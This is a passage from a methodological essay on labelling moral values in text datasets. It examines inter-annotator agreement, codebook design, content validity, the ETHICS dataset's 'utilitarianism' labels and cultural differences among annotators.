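| After, if annotators adopted a common habit | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

In the last row, agreement is much higher, but no annotator recognises benevolence any better. The panel as a whole does worse, because individual biases that used to cancel out have been replaced by one that the annotators share.

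Papers often say too little for readers to tell these outcomes apart. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) criticises what it calls "resolution by consensus" in education research, where a paper reports only that annotators discussed their disagreements until kappa reached, say, 0.80. A team that keeps talking until kappa reaches 0.80 will report at least 0.80 regardless of how its members came to agree. The paper adds that forcing a consensus can delete legitimate ambiguity from the data. In our example, it would erase the even split over the shelter sentence.

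### Special-case rules

Teams usually turn the outcome of such discussions into rules. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Moralization Corpus*, a study of moralizations in German texts. A moralization is a passage that invokes a moral value to support a demand. Six annotators with a background in linguistics practised on 200 moralizations, marking the values, the demands and the people involved. The team used this exercise to find where annotations varied and which categories or examples caused trouble, then added examples and special-case rules to the manual before the main annotation began.

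The best evidence of how much detailed rules can raise agreement comes from an experiment on hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of annotation. Descriptive annotation collects annotators' own beliefs, much as a survey does. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one belief, which the dataset's creators write into the guidelines. To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

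The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group received detailed guidelines, was asked to set personal feelings aside, and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The third group, a control, answered the same question as the second but saw only a short definition of hate speech as a post that is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. Agreement is given as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

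| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The short definition didn't raise agreement. The first and third groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts their members disagreed about, so Röttger and colleagues infer that people given little instruction tend to fall back on their own views.

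Some of the contrast comes from the study's design. Three earlier annotators had split two to one on every post, and each group had ten men and ten women because the team expected this mix to increase disagreement. There was therefore more disagreement for the guidelines to remove than in an ordinary sample. The control group's prompt also omitted the request to set feelings aside, so the guidelines may not explain the whole gap between 0.15 and 0.78.

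The experiment measured only agreement and had no outside check on the labels, but we can compare the second group, the 20 annotators with guidelines, with the earlier annotators, whose majority had called exactly half of the posts hateful. If the percentages are averages over pairs of annotators, 93.72% agreement and a kappa of 0.78 imply a chance agreement of about 71%. With two labels, this means the second group used one of them in about 83% of its judgements, so at least a third of its judgements must contradict the earlier majority. Neither set of labels is ground truth, and the other two groups departed from the earlier majority nearly as much. Still, the second group agreed closely about posts that the earlier annotators had labelled quite differently.

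A short definition made no difference, which is the important result for value labels. Annotators given one sentence on benevolence may well keep using the everyday meaning of the word. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over, because the annotators answered one yes-or-no question about posts of at most 140 characters, while many value codebooks offer ten or more labels. The guidelines also differ in status, because a social media company can decide what its own policy counts as hate speech, but a team that uses Schwartz's name for a value has already accepted his definition.

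### Retraining

New rules help little until annotators learn them, so the next step is more training, which can be extensive. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, a collection of 16,123 comments, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained 27 undergraduate research assistants for two months with lectures, readings, discussions and practice annotation. Early on, the annotators discussed their disagreements and changed some labels.

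Training of this kind doesn't always raise agreement much. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) reports six studies of how people label moral foundations in news articles. In the first four, students read political news from outlets such as Reuters and *The New York Times* and chose the most prominent foundation in each article. Everyone took an online course of about an hour, with definitions, worked examples and comprehension checks they had to pass to continue, and some students received far more training.

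| Training | Annotators | Mean kappa between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Online course only | More than 220 | 0.13 |
| Online course and weekly one-hour meetings | 3 | 0.15 |
| Online course, year-long seminars on the theory, weekly meetings and homework | 19 | 0.20 |

The students in the seminars did slightly better, but their agreement was still far below the usual standards. Weber and colleagues collected reliabilities from earlier studies of moral foundations, and most were between 0.73 and 1.00. They suspect that some of those figures are inflated. Annotators often belong to the research team or can talk to one another during training and even during coding, so they may gradually adapt to each other's choices and to the results the team expects. Weber and colleagues taught their own course online partly to avoid this.

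That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the better-trained students also met every week and still agreed poorly. The material was probably part of the problem. A long political article may describe suffering, unfair treatment and disloyalty, and knowing the theory well doesn't help anyone decide which is most prominent. Weber and colleagues call news a worst case partly for this reason and partly because journalists try to avoid open moralising. The guidelines in the hate speech experiment, by contrast, gave annotators criteria for the question they had to answer. Training seems to raise agreement more when it includes a rule for the cases that divide annotators than when it only deepens their understanding of the theory. The comparison between groups is also loose, because the students came from two universities and were not randomly assigned to a level of training.

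For the last two studies, Weber and colleagues replaced this task with a quicker one. They told each annotator which foundation to look for and asked them to highlight the relevant passages. First 227 students did this, then 557 members of the public. The team then checked which of the five foundations' highlights each new highlight most resembled. Guessing would match the assigned foundation about 20% of the time. The match rate was 28% to 31% among students who worked on a single foundation throughout, and 22% to 31% among members of the public. Both groups did clearly better than simulated annotators who highlighted at random.

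Weber and colleagues conclude that lightly trained crowds reach acceptable agreement, and that their labels may be more valid because moral foundations are themselves quick intuitions. The first claim depends on a generous standard, since beating random highlights is much easier than reaching a kappa of 0.80. The annotators also didn't have to decide whether an article was about care or loyalty, the choice on which the earlier groups had disagreed. Earlier annotators had agreed relatively well on the students' 20 articles. The validity argument is reasonable for labels of how ordinary readers respond to an article, but weaker for labels of what the text says.

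### Choosing annotators and adjudicating

Trager and colleagues warn that focusing on maximising agreement can inflate it artificially and suppress natural variation in moral judgement. They encouraged annotators to be consistent, but not to raise agreement by relying on stereotypes instead of their own beliefs. They then chose five of the 27 annotators to label the rest of the corpus, partly for their commitment to the project and partly for their reliability relative to the others.

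These choices are less contradictory than they look. An annotator who clicks at random or hasn't understood the task will have low agreement, and removing that person improves the labels. But an annotator who is right when the others are wrong will also have low agreement. Suppose three of our four annotators mark every kind act as benevolence, while the fourth checks whether the people involved know each other. The fourth is the only one who applies Schwartz's definition, but she has the lowest agreement, so selection on agreement would remove her and raise kappa. The Reddit corpus is not an extreme case, since most of its kappas remained low even after selection.

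A team can reduce this risk by comparing annotators with a standard other than each other's labels. Thomas and colleagues describe a classroom observation protocol in which trainees must reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer before collecting data. This is better than comparing trainees with one another if the trainer applies the definition correctly, but it also passes on any mistakes the trainer makes. For benevolence, the team could include texts whose label follows directly from the definition, such as one about a man who drives his brother to hospital and another about a donor who pays for wells in a country she has never visited. An annotator who gives both texts the same label has missed the distinction, even if their colleagues agree with them.

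The remaining disagreements go to an adjudicator. In the Moralization Corpus, two annotators first decided independently whether each passage was a moralization (kappa = 0.71), and an expert from the research team settled the passages on which they differed. An adjudicator with a better grasp of the construct will correct many errors, but can't correct an error that both annotators made if they see only the disagreements.

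Becker and colleagues later had three experts recheck the neutral passages in the part of the corpus reserved for testing language models, and the experts relabeled 278 of them as moralizations. Mainly because of this, 45% of the passages in the test portion now count as moralizations, compared with 18% in the rest. The adjudicator may have mislabeled some of the 278, and the three experts may have read the passages too broadly. Even so, the team rejected many of the original labels despite a kappa of 0.71 and an expert's rulings.

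The team calculates the published kappa from the two annotators' original labels, but users of the dataset receive the labels after the expert's adjudication. If the expert tends to favour benevolence in doubtful cases, that preference affects the final labels but not kappa.

### When a team may stipulate the label

Much of this criticism assumes that there is a right label for annotators to find. A team could reply that it is entitled to define its own categories, a position Röttger and colleagues defend for prescriptive annotation. A company that moderates content needs models that apply its policy consistently, and it has no use for a record of what each annotator thinks. Detailed guidelines also show which belief the team chose, so outsiders can examine it and object. On this view, following the guidelines is the annotators' task, so training them to do it doesn't contaminate their judgement.

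Training annotators to follow a shared rule is defensible when the team defines the category itself. For example, a charity that wants to find every text that mentions unpaid help may call the category "benevolence" and train annotators until they all apply its rule the same way. High agreement is then a sign that they followed the rule, but the rule may not fit the value that users of the dataset will think the label measures. If the label is named after Schwartz's benevolence, the team has to check the rule against his theory.

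Agreement on labels is not enough even to show that annotators followed the rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of annotators classify 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, using 12 guidelines. One pair chose labels in the usual way. The other pair recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, without being told which label each guideline led to, and the researchers then derived the labels from these records.

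In the second pair, alpha was 0.46 for the labels and 0.29 for the guidelines on the first hundred sentences, and 0.58 and 0.39 on the second hundred. The annotators quite often reached the same label using different rules. Agreeing on 12 guidelines is harder than agreeing on two labels, though, and with only four annotators the exact figures don't mean much. The pair that worked in the usual way had slightly higher agreement on labels, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.62, but reported consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relying more on their own criteria as the study went on. They may have absorbed the guidelines by then, or they may have shared a general sense of what sounds subjective. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Recording the guidelines shows the difference, but it took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences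 instead of 60.

### Checking what the training added

To find out how much of its agreement comes from discussion, a team can save every annotator's first labels and calculate kappa for both the first and final labels. It can also check why labels changed. The discussion probably helped if annotators gave reasons that refer to the text and the definition, and probably didn't if the minority simply moved to the majority's label each time. After training, the team should also measure agreement on new texts that nobody has discussed. Thomas and colleagues recommend that papers report who the annotators were, how the codebook changed, what the disagreements were about and how the team resolved them.

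The team can also give the codebook to new annotators who have never met the first group. If the new annotators agree with the first group about as much as its members agree with each other, the codebook contains most of what annotators need. If they agree much less, the first group learned something in training that nobody wrote down.

Becker and colleagues came close to running this check. They gave five people the same detailed written instructions and had them judge 150 passages. Two student assistants with a few months' experience on the project called 23–24% of the passages moralizations. Three experts, who had worked on it for one to more than two years, averaged 38% and agreed with one another more than the students did. Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition, and that people broaden their judgement as they become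 familiar with the definition. The written instructions were evidently not enough to bring the students to the experts' reading, and complete newcomers might have differed even more. The result doesn't show whose reading was better, because the experts may have understood the definition more fully or may have developed a common habit while working together.

New annotators who follow the same codebook will repeat its mistakes, so adding them can't reveal those mistakes. To look for mistakes in the codebook, the team can write two competing versions, randomly assign annotators to one or the other, and give everyone the same texts. One version might restrict benevolence to helping people the helper knows, while the other includes all voluntary help. Annotators could reach a kappa of 0.80 within each group even if the two groups labeled every text about charity to strangers differently.

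Changing the codebook can change the label a text receives. In the coding guide for the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues relabel a few tweets from the older Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus under a newer version of the theory, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve). Some changes only make the old label more precise, such as "fairness" becoming "equality" for a tweet about police officers treating everyone equally. But another tweet changes from "non-moral" to "proportionality". It reports that crowds had chanted "No justice, no peace" after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody in Baltimore. Trager and colleagues chose these tweets as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often labels would change across the whole corpus. A team could apply both codebooks to its own texts to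 measure how often the labels change, and compare each text that changed label with the definition in the theory.

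## When the codebook departs from the definition of the value

A codebook can depart from the definition of a value in two ways. It can leave out part of the construct, so that annotators never mark texts that express that part. It can also include something outside the construct, so that annotators mark texts that don't express the value at all. Messick calls the first fault construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance. Annotators can agree closely with one another despite either fault.

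Changing one answer option in a questionnaire can change how many people appear to hold a value. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes a questionnaire by Ronald Inglehart that asks people which goals their country should pursue. It classes them as materialists, who put economic and physical security first, or postmaterialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. Replacing the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of materialists. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. Both options picked up worries about the current economy, which are not part of a lasting value.

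### Four texts about benevolence

Schwartz limits benevolence to the welfare of people one is in frequent personal contact with. Suppose one team shortens this to "helping others", and another tells its annotators to look for "kind or caring language". Both rules sound like fair summaries and are easy to apply. The table compares how these rules and the care foundation would apply to four invented texts.

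| Text | Benevolence as Schwartz defines it | "Helping others" | "Kind or caring language" | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My brother couldn't make his rent, so I lent him the money." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I sent half my bonus to earthquake survivors on the other side of the world." | No (universalism) | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Good morning to my lovely neighbours! Hugs to every one of you!" | Probably not | No | Yes | Probably not |
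| "I took my best friend's car keys and called him a drunken fool. He isn't speaking to me." | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |

The "kind or caring language" rule mislabels the loan, the greeting and the car keys. It labels the donation correctly only because the donor happens to write plainly. The greeting is the most debatable case because a cheerful message may do a lonely neighbour some good, but nothing in the text presents the neighbours' welfare as the writer's goal.

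The "helping others" rule is much better, and its only clear mistake is labeling the donation as benevolence. How many errors this causes depends on the texts. Suppose 90 of every 100 texts about helping on a charity's website concern strangers. Annotators who follow the rule will label all 100 as benevolence and be wrong about 90. On a forum for people who look after elderly parents, they might be wrong about only five in 100. Agreement could be equally high on both sites, so a team that tested its codebook on the forum would have no warning of the errors it would produce on the charity's website.

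The rule also misses benevolence that is expressed in ways other than help. Schwartz lists five specific values that mainly represent benevolence: being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. "I told my wife about the debt before the bank could" may express benevolence through honesty, but an annotator looking for help would pass over it. If the five words were simply copied into the codebook, annotators would probably mark honesty on a tax return as benevolence too. In Schwartz's theory, a specific value represents a basic value when acting on it promotes the basic value's central goal, and honesty on a tax return does nothing in particular for one's friends and family.

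A codebook also has to deal with texts that express several values. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at once. He lists "reciprocation of favors" under security, so a loan to a brother is harder to code if the writer is lending in return for an earlier loan from him. If annotators must choose one value, the codebook needs a theory-based rule for choosing.

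### Labels without definitions

A team may give its labellers no definition. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples of Schwartz's ten values, but the language models that labelled the same 1,000 Russian texts were given only the names. Across the 20 models in the main analysis, 29.5% of the labels for universalism texts were "benevolence", while only 2.9% of the labels for benevolence texts were "universalism".

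The direction of the error fits the broad everyday meaning of "benevolence". The research team examined 23 universalism texts that at least half of the models had labelled benevolence. The main pattern was that the models reduced concern for everyone to care between individuals. The team warns that this error can turn a demand for equal access into a story about charity.

The missing definitions can't be the whole explanation. With the same prompt, one model made this error on 80% of the universalism texts, while the most accurate model made most of the common errors fairly rarely. The study didn't test any models with definitions, so it can't show how much definitions would have helped. The reference labels came from two other language models, but the pattern persisted in the 611 texts for which both human annotators had independently chosen the reference label.

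The paper's short gloss of benevolence, "welfare of close others", keeps the restriction but changes it slightly, from frequent personal contact to closeness. This excludes a disliked colleague one sees every day and may include a childhood friend who emigrated. The difference will affect the labels of few texts, whereas many labels depend on whether the codebook mentions the relationship at all.

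### What counts as care

"Care" is harder to define because the word can refer to several things. A text may express concern about suffering ("I can't bear to think of them waiting in the cold"), approve of caring ("The night nurses were so gentle with my father"), or only mention harm ("The flood injured forty people"). The first two examples express care as Moral Foundations Theory defines it. The sentence about the flood reports injuries without any moral attitude towards them, but an annotator who looks for words about harm will mark it as well.

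In their paper on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, Trager and colleagues give a definition from the 2023 revision of moral foundations theory, but they give annotators a slightly different one in the coding guide.

| Definition in the paper | Definition in the annotators' guide | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding emotional and physical damage or harm "to others" | Avoiding such damage "to another individual" | Annotators may hesitate over harm to a group |
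| Virtues of kindness, gentleness and nurturing | The same three virtues | None |
| Vices of meanness, violence and abuse | No vices in the definition, though "cruel" and "exploit" appear in a list of example words | Annotators have to learn from other parts of the guide that condemning cruelty counts |

These differences are small, and the rest of the guide makes up for most of them. It gives "This decision hurts so many people!" as an expression of care, which settles the doubt about groups. It explains that a text can invoke a foundation by praising good conduct or condemning bad conduct. It also tells annotators that a word from the list is only a hint of moral concern, so they should mark it only when the writer uses it in a moral sense.

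The worked examples depart further from the theory. In one, a tweet's writer threatens to attack Hurricane Sandy if it hurts anyone they love. Care is a reasonable label because the writer is worried about them, but the guide's explanation is that the writer "threatens violence (vice) if loved ones are hurt". Elsewhere the guide describes an expression of vice as a judgement that something bad shouldn't happen, and threatening violence is not the same as condemning it. An annotator who learned from this explanation might label any threat as care.

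The guide also gives the label purity to a tweet that calls it "absolutely disgusting" that retailers exploit a storm to sell their goods. The theory's purity foundation concerns bodily and spiritual contamination, which has little to do with profiting from a storm. The label seems to be based on the word "disgusting", which people often use for anything they strongly disapprove of. Annotators could learn from the guide to treat that word as a sign of purity.

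Even with flawless examples, the corpus would have one "care" label for both praise of kindness and condemnation of cruelty. The older Twitter corpus had separate labels for care and harm. Combining them follows the theory, which treats them as two sides of one foundation. However, if "care" became more common on a forum, a researcher couldn't tell whether its members had become kinder or angrier, so the label would be a poor measure of compassion.

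### "Utilitarianism" in the ETHICS dataset

The gap between a label and its theory can be much wider. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples for testing what language models know about morality. Its sections cover justice, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), virtue ethics (which centres on good character), utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

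For the utilitarianism section, crowd workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked each pair by how pleasant it was for the person in it, as a typical American would see it. In one pair, somebody eats an apple that turns out to be sour, or eats a laundry detergent pod that turns out to be sour. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the team discarded those that caused substantial disagreement. The remaining labels, for about 23,000 pairs, are therefore ones on which workers largely agreed. We can compare the task with the definition of utilitarianism that Hendrycks and colleagues quote:

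| Utilitarianism in the definition | The workers' task | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual's well-being counts | Consider the person in the scenario | Effects on everyone else |
| The aim is the highest possible well-being | Judge pleasantness | Any part of well-being other than pleasure |
| The theory concerns what we should bring about | Rank two situations | What anyone ought to do |

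Suppose a man finds a wallet. In one scenario he keeps it and spends the money on a good dinner, and in the other he returns it and eats toast. The dinner is more pleasant for him, but a utilitarian would also count the owner's loss and might well rank the second scenario higher.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that the ETHICS dataset lacks content validity. They object that treating utilitarianism as being only about pleasure and pain confuses it with hedonism, which is one specific version of it. They make a similar argument about deontology and virtue ethics. Every plausible moral theory addresses rules, character and consequences, and the theories differ in which they treat as basic. A rule utilitarian, for example, follows rules but selects them for their good consequences. The deontology prompts test whether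 a model can apply a rule, which it could do equally well under any of the theories.

They also relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three sections named after a moral theory. Their labels differed from the crowd workers' on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context, and that a model could answer 18% of the deontology prompts just by knowing what is physically impossible.

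The 19% is weaker evidence than the argument about the theory. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 28%. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin report no agreement figure for their own labels, and training in philosophy doesn't make someone a better judge of what a typical American finds pleasant. The relabelling can also only show that some pairs are wrongly ordered by pleasantness. Even if the philosophers had agreed with the workers on every pair, the labels would still have measured pleasantness for one person.

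Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They say they chose pleasantness because pleasure and pain influence well-being particularly strongly, and in discussing future work, they grant that well-being may have several components. They also say they aim to test whether models know about the factors each theory emphasises, which is more modest than testing whether models follow the theory. Given that aim, it makes sense to include pleasantness, but doing so justifies a label such as "pleasantness for the person described" rather than the name of a whole moral theory.

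The name matters because other researchers reuse it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses the task to help compare methods for training language models. It accurately describes the task as ranking scenarios by how pleasant they are for the character, but gives the results under the heading "Utilitarianism". A reader who saw only the results would naturally think that one method had given the model a better grasp of utilitarian ethics.

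### How often papers state their theory

Readers can't compare a codebook with a theory the research team never names. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing, collected mainly through searches in January 2023. Sixty-one of them (66.3%) didn't define the moral terms they used.

More papers at least mentioned a source. Fifty-nine mentioned a framework from moral psychology, which studies how people make moral judgements. Of these, 49 drew on Moral Foundations Theory and six on Schwartz's theory. Twenty-six mentioned a theory from moral philosophy, which concerns what is right, though only 16 went into any detail. Ten mentioned both fields and 17 mentioned neither.

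Vida and colleagues found that papers drawing on Moral Foundations Theory defined moral values differently, even though they used the same theory. The papers defined them as principles of right and wrong, as abstract ideas behind our judgements, or as motivations that drive our opinions and actions. Annotators using the first definition would look for a judgement of someone's conduct, while those using the last would look for a reason to act, which a text can give without judging anyone.

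Vida and colleagues hired two annotators to check their analysis on 25 of the papers, and report an alpha of 0.707. This suggests that other readers can largely reproduce their coding, but their standard for what counts as a definition can be questioned just as any codebook can. They also counted only the definitions stated in the papers, and a team with a good codebook may have left its definitions out. The survey therefore shows that readers of most of these papers would struggle to tell whether the labels are faulty, not that two thirds of the datasets have faulty labels.

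### Testing a codebook against the theory

A team can test content validity before anyone labels a text. It starts with a facet table, which lists every part of the definition and the rule that covers it. Here is one for the "helping others" codebook, with an added rule that annotators should count donations:

| Part of Schwartz's definition | Rule in the codebook | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The beneficiaries are people in frequent personal contact | None | Missing |
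| Improving their welfare | "Helping others" | Covered |
| Preserving their welfare | "Helping others" | Unclear, since annotators may not count preventing harm |
| Honesty, forgiveness, loyalty and responsibility towards them | None | Missing |
| None | "Count donations" | Foreign, unless the donor is in regular contact with the recipients |

An empty cell in the middle column means the codebook omits part of the definition, and an empty cell in the left column means a rule has no basis in the definition. The team should fill in the left column from the theory before looking at its rules. Otherwise it will tend to read the codebook's contents into the definition.

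The next step is to ask experts on the theory to rate each rule. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarise such ratings. Each expert says whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The content validity ratio is then:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. Suppose ten experts rate three possible rules for benevolence:

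| Rule | Experts who call it essential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The helper is in regular contact with the beneficiary | 8 | (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6 |
| Preventing harm counts as well as giving help | 5 | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 |
| The writer uses warm language | 2 | (2 − 5) / 5 = −0.6 |

A ratio of 0.6, which means that eight of ten experts called a rule essential, could still be due to chance. If each expert decided by tossing a coin, at least eight would call the rule essential about 5.5% of the time, and at least nine would about 1% of the time. A team with a small panel should therefore look for near-unanimity before concluding that the ratio reflects more than chance.

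Near-unanimity doesn't prove that a rule fits the definition either, because Lawshe's ratio also measures agreement and so has the same weakness as kappa. Experts who learned the theory from the same teacher may share a misreading of it. Experts who know little about Schwartz may all rely on the everyday meaning of "benevolence", which would give "helping others" a ratio of 1. In the invented panel, the rule about preventing harm gets a ratio of 0, yet Schwartz's definition explicitly includes preserving people's welfare. Here the text of the theory should outweigh the experts' vote. The ratio also covers only the rules that the experts see, so a codebook can score highly on every rule and still omit half the construct.

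The team can make the experts' judgement more informative by asking each expert to list the parts of the construct before seeing the codebook, and to cite the passage in the theory that supports each rating. It can also recruit experts from different research groups and have them work separately. As a check, it can plant a rule that clearly doesn't belong, such as the one about warm language, and remove one that does. If the panel approves the planted rule and doesn't notice the missing one, its approval of the other rules is weak evidence that they belong.

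### When the theory is disputed

Psychologists disagree about some of the theories that serve as the standard for codebooks. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, point out that Moral Foundations Theory, which has several separate foundations, competes with the Theory of Dyadic Morality, which centres moral judgement on harm. Take a text condemning vandals who smeared paint over an altar. The natural label under Moral Foundations Theory is purity. A researcher who thinks that moral judgement is always about harm would ask whom the writer believes the vandals hurt, and might object to treating "purity" and "harm" as separate categories at all. Annotators can't settle that dispute by agreeing on a label.

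Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose that teams publish a short card with each evaluation of a language model's social or moral abilities. The card records how the theory defines the ability, which parts of it the evaluation covers, how the tasks and scoring represent those parts, and which conclusions the results can't support. They illustrate the need for the second entry with empathy. Many tests of empathy check whether a model recognises an emotion or replies in a matching tone. Psychologists distinguish this from empathic concern, the motivation to help, and from personal distress, anxiety on one's own behalf. A reply that offers support and one that merely mirrors the user's distress can receive the same score if empathy is scored as a single number.

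The same entries would work for a value codebook, and Trager and colleagues include such a card with the Reddit corpus. The two teams share several members. To fill in a card, a team must commit to a particular version of one theory, but not everyone has to accept that theory. The card is only documentation, so a team that has misread Schwartz will record its misreading on it.

If two theories lead to different labels, a team can write a codebook for each and report both sets of results. Blending the definitions is worse, because the resulting label may fit neither theory. Annotators could also record the facts that the theories' labels depend on. For the four texts about benevolence, they could note who benefits, whether the writer is in regular contact with them, what happens to their welfare, and whether the writer approves. Researchers could then use these notes to derive "benevolence"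 under Schwartz's definition or "care" under Moral Foundations Theory, and could revise the labels if the theory changed. This takes longer than choosing a label, and each note needs its own definition. Annotators would still have to decide, for instance, whether a neighbour the writer greets every morning but has never otherwise spoken to counts as regular contact.

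## What annotators from similar backgrounds share

A codebook can't settle every case, so annotators fill the gaps with what they already believe about families, neighbours and duty. If they share those beliefs, they fill the gaps in the same way and their labels match. An agreement coefficient measures only how much the recruited annotators differ from one another, so an assumption they all make can't lower it. The assumption still affects the labels, and anyone who uses the dataset will mistake its effect for the value being measured.

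Take the sentence "My father didn't want me to take the job in Lisbon, so I turned it down." Suppose the annotators in one pool grew up in families where adult children give their parents' wishes a lot of weight. They label the sentence "loyalty", or "care" if they picture an ageing father who lives alone. Annotators in a second pool expect adults to choose their own jobs, so they picture someone giving in to pressure and label it "constraint".

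The writer's reason for obeying isn't in the sentence, so both pools have assumed one. Yet the annotators within each pool could agree perfectly on this sentence and others like it. A team that hired only the first pool would see matching labels and have no reason to reread the sentence. In the three-part model from earlier, the assumption about families is a shared cue, and hiring more people who make it wouldn't reduce its effect.

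### How Americans labelled nineteen values

Living in the same country doesn't guarantee that annotators share such assumptions. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from the X feeds of 281 US users for Schwartz's nineteen values. Each annotator rated 30 posts, which gave 32,370 annotations and a median of six annotators per post. Ratings ran from 0 to 6, and annotators rated a narrow value only if they had first marked the broader group it belongs to. Before starting, everyone practised on four posts with clear answers, and the team turned away people who got fewer than two of four test posts right.

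The annotators still disagreed widely. For each post, the team compared two annotators' scores for the nineteen values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the values in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.201 between two annotators and 0.260 between one annotator and the mean of the others. Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure understates agreement. If two annotators each give one point to a single value but choose different values, their scores match on the other seventeen, but the correlation is about −0.05. The calculation also leaves out pairs who both gave 0 to every value, although they agree completely.

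The team also measured the average distance between one annotator's rating of a value and the mean rating of the others. The table gives this distance for eleven values, and for the other eight it is between 0.69 and 1.33. The last column gives the average rating for posts that a language model had not flagged for that value when the team was choosing its sample.

| Value | Average distance from other annotators | Average rating of unflagged posts |
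|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| Universal concern | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Rule conformity | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| Tradition | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Self-directed actions | 1.12 | 0.73 |
| Achievement | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Annotators seem to agree most on personal security mainly because they rarely saw it. When nearly everyone gives a 0, the distances between ratings have to be small. Relative to the average rating, the distance is larger for personal security than for caring.

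Some annotators disagreed because they focused on different parts of a post. In one post, a professional football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator saw dependability and caring in the thanks, while another saw a story about the player's success.

For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly annotators held a value also predicted whether they would find it in a post. The eight include achievement, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security, but not caring, tradition or conformity. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. If so, annotators who all prize independence might agree that many posts express self-direction.

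These annotators were a varied group, with about as many leaning Republican as Democrat. A team that recruits students from a single department could get much higher agreement even if the students interpreted the posts no more accurately.

### Ratings of offensiveness in 21 countries

Judgements of offensive language, which depend partly on people's moral values, differed between countries in one study. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 40 social media comments each on a five-point scale. They grouped the countries into eight regions. Average ratings were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in a region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, and highest in Latin America (1.13) and the Arab countries (1.19). Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions.

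Half of the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language. The differences between regions were smaller in this half but still significant, so participants from different regions still interpreted the definition differently.

Participants also completed a questionnaire on moral foundations. Their concern about care and purity accounted for part of the difference between regions. Within countries, people who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

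Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Nationality still matters when all the annotators come from one country, because averaging their ratings reduces only the individual part. With eleven annotators per comment, that part falls to 39.5 / 11 ≈ 3.6, which equals the country and region parts combined. With a hundred, it falls to 0.4. The average from a large panel in one country is therefore affected more by its members' shared background than by their individual differences.

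These percentages describe people's general tendency to give high or low ratings. That tendency has more effect on how many comments count as offensive than on which comments do. The percentages don't cover cases like the job in Lisbon, where two annotator pools differ about one kind of text.

### Moral profiles within a pool

Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, looked at annotators' moral outlooks directly. They studied "canceling", in which people publicly shame celebrities for conduct they find offensive and try to exclude them from public life. Their 57 annotators were students of language technology, activists against online discrimination, and AI researchers. The annotators labelled 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities as attacking the celebrity, defending them or neutral, and rated how unacceptable they found each comment on a four-point scale.

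Alpha was 0.501 for stance and 0.222 for acceptability. Stance concerns what the commenter meant, whereas acceptability also depends on the annotator's own morality, so annotators who read a comment the same way can still disagree about whether it is acceptable. A value label resembles stance if the codebook asks which value the writer puts forward, but it becomes more like acceptability if annotators start judging the writer.

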